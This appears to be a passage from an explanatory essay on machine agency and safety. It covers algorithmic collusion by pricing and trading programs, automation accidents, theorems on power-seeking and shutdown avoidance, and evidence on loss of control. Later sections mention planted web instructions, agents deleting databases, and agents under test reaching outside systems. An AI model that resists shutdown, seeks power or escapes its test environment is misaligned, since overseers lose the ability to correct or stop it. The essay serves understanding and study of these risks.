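Calvano and his co-authors reply that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it in the market. Newer methods, including ones that use language models, may also need far fewer rounds. Some markets are already fast enough that a trading program making 100 decisions a second would get through 850,000 in less than two and a half hours. But a program that has learned in advance to cooperate with one opponent may not cooperate with an unfamiliar one.

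Stephanie Assad and her co-authors treated sudden changes in how German petrol stations set prices as signs that the stations had adopted pricing software. In areas with only two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted it. This fits the simulations, but the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and couldn't show that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

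Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the idea to financial markets in the working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their programs also use Q-learning, but choose from a short list of order sizes instead of prices. Each program is given an asset's true value. If they all buy heavily whenever the price is below that value, the price quickly rises to match it and little profit remains. They would earn more if they all bought less.

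The simulation includes other traders who buy and sell at random, and a market maker who sets the price after seeing the total orders. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and made higher profits than they would have by competing, again without communicating. Prices also reflected the asset's true value less accurately, which harms anyone who relies on those prices.

Dou and his co-authors found two ways this happened. In one, there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect information, so an unusual price was a good sign that some program had traded too aggressively. The others responded by trading aggressively themselves, much as the pricing programs punished a price cut.

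When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a large order would earn 5 on average but happens to lose 20 because of other people's trades. The program lowers its estimate for large orders and may never try one again, which leaves the error uncorrected. If a small order does unusually well, the program keeps choosing it and soon corrects its estimate. The uncorrected errors therefore tend to make the program too cautious. Since all the programs share this bias, they all end up trading less, as a cartel would want. Even learning programs can thus do this kind of harm without skill, through a mechanism the economists call "artificial stupidity".

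### Whether the machines resisted correction

Narrow machines can do a lot of harm when they are fast, numerous or physically strong. Skill in pursuing a goal was the main cause of the harm only in some of the simulations.

| Case | What made the harm large | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of 2010 | Speed, and many programs reacting to each other | A five-second pause in trading |
| Knight Capital | Speed, and orders without a limit | Disconnecting the router |
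| Robot deaths | Physical strength, with no check for people in the way | Cutting and locking the power |
| Simulated pricing | Learned punishment of price cuts | Changing the programs or switching them off |

None of the machines in the accidents resisted correction. Knight's router kept trading because the staff didn't know which part was faulty, and their repair failed because they misunderstood the problem. The 1979 robot kept working because it had received no signal to stop. A machine that is hard to stop in time can be as deadly as one that resists, but better switches and alarms are enough to deal with it.

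The machines didn't act outside their domains either. The 2010 program sold only E-Minis. Its effects reached the stock market because traders who profit from price differences between the two markets bought E-Minis and sold shares. Knight's router traded only shares, although it traded far too many.

The simulated pricing programs came closest to resistance. If a regulator ordered one of the firms to lower its price for a single round, both programs would be back near their old prices several rounds later. But a thermostat also corrects for an open window. Like a thermostat, a pricing program can't stop its owner from changing its settings or switching it off, because all it can do is choose among 15 prices.

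## How capability changes the importance of agency for safety

Knight Capital's faulty router lost a large amount of money, but it did nothing to prevent people from switching it off. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a sufficiently capable system to resist being switched off. They disagree about how much the danger depends on agency, and they hold three main positions.

- Agency matters only once a system is capable and general. A welding robot may well be an agent, but it can't understand or affect anything beyond its weld.
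- Agency matters at every level of capability, because people who let a machine act without approval give up a chance to stop its mistakes.
- Strong optimisation, meaning a powerful search for ways to reach a goal, is dangerous with or without agency. A planner that only gives advice could still recommend a disastrous plan.

All three positions can loosely define an agent as a system that acts toward an objective without a person approving each step. Most of the formal work concerns capable, general systems. The 2012 participant was also thinking about what more powerful machines might do.

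### Why a trading program does not resist being switched off

A human trader who hears that his firm is about to dismiss him can argue, hide his losses or copy the client list. The quoting program can only post pairs of prices. Its model doesn't represent the switch that would turn it off, and no pair of prices would disable that switch. If its developers made its forecasts ten times more accurate, it would probably earn more money, but it still couldn't resist being turned off.

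A trading program can learn to avoid shutdown in a limited way. Suppose the firm's risk system halts the program for the day once it has lost $50,000, and developers train a new version by trial and error to maximize its daily profit. Since a halted program loses the rest of the day's profit, this version may learn to quote more cautiously as its losses approach $50,000. In a sense it has learned to avoid being switched off, although its model doesn't represent a switch. But it can do this only by trading carefully, which is what the firm wanted. The firm would have more reason to worry if the program could also edit the loss limit and had a model good enough to predict the effect.

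### Goals that help with almost any other goal

A capable agent might resist a shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. He argued that some instrumental goals are "convergent", because they would help with many final goals in many situations.

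Nick Bostrom's examples of final goals are deliberately odd, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, because he thought almost any goal could be combined with almost any level of intelligence. An agent with that goal has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't count once it is off. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a future version that counted shells would leave the sand uncounted.

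Bostrom preferred not to call these goals "drives". Most people have a reason to file their tax returns, because filing avoids trouble that would interfere with whatever else they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. These reasons can also be outweighed. An agent might deliberately change its own goals, for example by adopting the final goal of keeping its promises, if others would otherwise refuse to deal with it.

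An agent can also have a reason that it fails to recognise. If someone stops the order-slicing program after seventeen minutes, 86,000 of the 120,000 shares remain unsold, so staying on would have served its objective, but the program cannot work this out. Bostrom held that a more intelligent agent is, other things being equal, more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. He mainly discussed hypothetical agents that reason far better than any human. His argument therefore supports the view that agency becomes more important for safety as capability grows.

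### A decision with and without an off switch

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put part of this argument into mathematical form. A reward function gives each possible state of the world a number. A policy is optimal for a reward function if it always takes the best action according to those numbers. Turner and his colleagues ask how many reward functions would make a given action the best one.

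In a simple hypothetical example, a machine can settle in one of three states, A, B or C, and its goal depends only on where it ends up in the long run. In a second version, the machine can also affect whether someone switches it off first.

```
Without a shutdown branch
  running → A, B or C

With a shutdown branch
  start → allow shutdown   → off
  start → prevent shutdown → running → A, B or C
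```

Suppose the four endings in the second version are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, but we don't know which is worth which. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the points, and "off" gets the 4 points in six of them. In the other 18, the best policy prevents the shutdown. If there were nine other endings instead of three, "off" would be best in only one case in ten. The machine needn't have anything against being off for this to happen, because more of the possible endings are available if it keeps running.

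The first version has three endings, and each is best in a third of the possible assignments. None of these assignments gives the machine a reason to prevent a shutdown, because its choice among A, B and C doesn't affect whether someone cuts the power. The same is true of the original quoting program.

Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for most reward functions, a policy that maximises average reward over the long run won't settle in any one particular state if it has several others to choose from. Permanent shutdown is a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is best for most reward functions. In their *Pac-Man* example, a ghost will kill the player if it goes left. Going right keeps the player alive, which leaves thousands of possible outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, although most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

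They also define the "power" of a state, which in simplified form is

```
power = average, over many reward functions, of the best long-run reward
        the agent can get from that state
```

If the reward of each ending is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and "running" has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. Preventing the shutdown therefore counts as seeking power. Turner and his co-authors prefer this measure to empowerment, which requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look.

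The tendency to prevent shutdown depends on looking more than one step ahead. If the machine chooses only by the reward of the next state, it compares "off" with "running". When the rewards are random in the same way, each of these two states is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the machine is as likely to allow the shutdown as to prevent it.

### The limits of the theorem

These results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues point out that real learned policies are rarely optimal. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results to a wide range of decision-makers that aren't optimal. These decision-makers only have to be "retargetable", which roughly means someone could make them pursue a different outcome by changing a setting such as the reward function.

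"Most" here means 18 of the 24 possible assignments of points, all weighted equally, but developers choose reward functions on purpose. The machine's owner could give "off" the 4 points, and the best policy would then allow a shutdown, even on days when she needed the machine to keep working. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

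Seeking power can lead an agent away from its best move. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go north to a state with a power of 3/4 or north-east to a state with a power of 2/3, but when rewards are random, going north is the best move only a third of the time. Turner and his co-authors say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to be general. A tiny program with a table of actions could learn the best policy for the tree above, and for most assignments of points that policy would prevent the shutdown. The program only needs a shutdown branch that its actions can affect. Generality matters because a system that can handle many situations is more likely to have such a branch available and to find it without help.

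### What a general agent has to know

To find such a branch, a system presumably needs some model of what its actions would do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sufficiently general agent must have one. The paper defines an agent as a policy that produces an action from a goal and the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a broken machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The theorem applies to any agent that succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent at every goal with up to *n* subgoals in sequence.

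They prove that the choices of such an agent contain a world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof gives a method for extracting this estimate by asking the agent to choose between incompatible goals. Suppose, to simplify, that a very general robot can try the same grasp 100 times, and that the grasp works with probability 0.7. Before the robot starts, an observer asks it to choose between two goals, that the grasp works at most *k* times or that it works more than *k* times. An ideal robot picks "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 onwards. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7.

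The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals:

```
error ≤ √( 2 × P × (1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )
```

P is the true probability, and δ is the agent's greatest failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.03 when *n* is 501. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. All their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

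*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to policies with some randomness. It also covers less general agents, which need to handle only long goals built from two different subgoals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that choose each action only for its immediate result. Richens and colleagues prove that even an ideal agent of this kind can make choices that contain no usable information about the probabilities. The picking robot helps explain why, since it only has to identify the grasp most likely to work. It would make the same choice whether two grasps worked with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.2. The robot may have a world model, but its success at single grasps doesn't prove that it does.

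It seems safe to conclude that a system that can carry out long and varied tasks in an office needs to know a good deal about how the office works, and that some of this knowledge could also help it avoid a shutdown. The two theorems together don't prove the stronger claim that a general agent must know about its off switch and will try to protect itself from it. Richens and colleagues assume that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes the permanent shutdown in Turner and colleagues' examples. An agent may also estimate rare events poorly, and being switched off could be one of them. Finally, Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about its environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

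### Whether a specialist can become a generalist

If generality is what makes agency dangerous, it matters whether a narrow system could become general simply by getting better at its task. Jebari and Lundborg deny that it could in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*. Their main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. On their account, an agent acts in ways it believes will bring about what it desires. They count a thermostat as a very specialised agent and a dog as a fairly general one.

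They argue that an agent's desires can be reinforced only from within, so an AI whose desires all concern one domain has nothing from which to develop a desire about another. However good AlphaZero became at Go, it would have no desire to obtain more computers, because none of its desires concerns anything outside the game. An agent could therefore be superintelligent with respect to its own desires without being general.

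A commenter on an online forum objected that this leaves no way for an AI to acquire its first desire in any domain. The commenter said desires can arise in two ways. An agent can work out that something new would help it get what it already wants, which is how Bostrom's instrumental goals arise, or something outside the agent can change it. For example, an untrained program has no desire to win at the computer game *StarCraft*, but training adjusts its stored numbers until it behaves as if it did. Training in a complex enough environment might also produce general agency.

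Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the training process was already part of the agent. According to the reply, it is a stretch to call a simple, blind process of adjustment a general agent just because it can produce one. The reply also contains an objection to calling a machine "superintelligent" if it only achieves its own goals, because a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would then qualify.

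Even if the reply is right, Jebari and Lundborg's point holds for a program that keeps training on the same narrow task. More games of Go would improve AlphaZero's moves, but the game contains no computers for it to acquire. Likewise, the quoting program won't become an entrepreneur by setting better prices. But the argument is much less reassuring about a system that developers train on a wide range of tasks, because no single domain limits what it learns.

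### Evidence from general-purpose systems

Developers already train large language models on such a range of tasks. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. They note that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation also have this loop. In their view, agents built on language models depart from these narrower systems because they are general-purpose, which creates new risks and opportunities.

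In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of properties that could help an AI escape its developers' control. They asked whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its findings were likely to apply outside the experiment. They rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence's quality and direction rather than a probability.

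The evidence for self-preservation was also weakly plausible, but it came from few studies or narrow experiments. For situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of itself, the evidence was slightly negative on balance. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues covered only systems available up to mid-2025 and warned that little can be concluded from the results about more capable ones. They think the theoretical arguments about instrumental goals still stand. So the evidence is too weak either to confirm those arguments for current systems or to dismiss them.

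### Planners that only give advice

People who see strong optimisation as the real danger wouldn't be reassured if AI companies built only advisers. In Yudkowsky's 2012 example, an AI only proposes a cancer cure, whose DNA sequence nobody can check. The dangerous step is finding the plan, which a person might then carry out in good faith.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen collects several ways advice could go wrong. The summary of a plan may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or describe the plan in the most attractive way. Users check advice less carefully as they come to trust it. An intelligent planner also has to plan how to search, and in doing so might discover instrumental goals like Bostrom's and begin to act on them.

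Advice can also change the situation it describes. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that traffic patterns change, sometimes for the worse. A program that forecasts share prices could have a similar effect. Suppose developers train one to be as accurate as possible, and it predicts that a share will rise from 10.00 to 10.50. Its clients rush to buy and push the price to 10.50, so the program has moved the market without placing an order. If it keeps learning from its results, it may start to produce more forecasts that come true because clients act on them.

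A reader could answer that Karnofsky's planner has no incentive to mislead anyone, because it scores outcomes by what the user asked for and not by whether the user accepts its advice. A bad plan would then be a mistake rather than a deception, and a careful user might notice it. This seems right for plans that people can check, but the user can't check the DNA sequence. A human check therefore gives less protection the further the planner's ability exceeds the user's.

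### Why advisers might turn into agents

Gwern doubts that advisers would remain advisers anyway. The first reason is economic. If a person has to approve every decision, that step limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the machine becomes:

```
greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that the person takes
```

If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, a perfect machine can only double the speed. If a trading program takes a thousandth of a second and a person takes a full second, improving the program saves at most 0.1% of the time. Removing the person makes each decision about a thousand times faster, so a trading firm that keeps the person will lose business to one that doesn't.

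The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the computers proposed moves and the humans picked among them. By around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

The second reason is that being able to act helps a system learn. A picking robot that chooses what to practise on can try more grasps on the parts it keeps dropping, whereas an adviser that learns from a fixed set of pictures can't get more of the kinds it gets wrong. Gwern adds that an agent should never do worse than an adviser, because it can limit itself to advice when acting wouldn't help. He admits this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

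The economic argument is strong for high-frequency trading, where a second is a long time, but weaker for a medical decision that a doctor reviews over a day, because a faster program would gain little. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change or stop it in places. Both of his reasons concern what people are likely to build, not whether it would be safe. If he is right, Karnofsky's hope that advanced AI would be a tool by default looks doubtful, even if tools might be much safer.

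### Harm from delegated action

The remaining view is that agency is worth worrying about even before machines have general intelligence. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and his co-authors count a system as more agentic if, among other things, its actions take effect without a person in between. They stress that the people who build and use such systems remain responsible for the harm. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors argue that the risk to people grows as they give AI agents more control.

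The accidents with narrow machines support this view up to a point. Knight Capital's router could do damage without intelligence because it was allowed to send orders. But delegating an action to a machine can also make things safer, as the automatic pause in E-Mini trading did in 2010. What people delegate, and the limits they set, may matter more for safety than whether they delegate.

### The actions now open to AI agents

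Researchers can partly observe what people delegate to agents built on language models. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. These are not tools in Karnofsky's sense but functions that an AI agent can call, such as one that searches the web or sends an email. They come in packages called MCP servers, which connect agents to outside programs and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

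Stein gathered 19,388 of these packages from public websites and used a language model to sort their tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

Half of the published tools were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end, largely because of tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of packages with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

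Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the packages, and counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. The figures leave out private tools and many that run on remote servers, and they may mostly reflect developers trying things out. They still suggest a move from reading to acting, as Gwern's argument predicts, but they can't show that it happened for his reasons.

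Stein explains how a wider action set can raise the risk even if the language model stays the same, but doesn't measure harm. An agent that reads the open web may come across instructions that a criminal has planted there. If it can only read and reason, it may mislead its user, but it can't send the criminal money. Agents have also deleted live databases by mistake because their tools allowed it. When many agents run on the same model, one faulty update can cause the same error in all of them at once.

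What a machine can do depends on both its capability and the actions available to it. The replay robot's controller could do nothing with a web browser, because it would still only send the arm to the next pose. A general-purpose agent can use the same browser to book a flight, move money or download malicious software. A firm can block a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, but it can't block a browser without losing its legitimate uses, so someone has to judge each use in context.

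An agent may be able to do more than its developers intend, even when they choose its tools carefully. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents under test had reached real computer systems outside the test.
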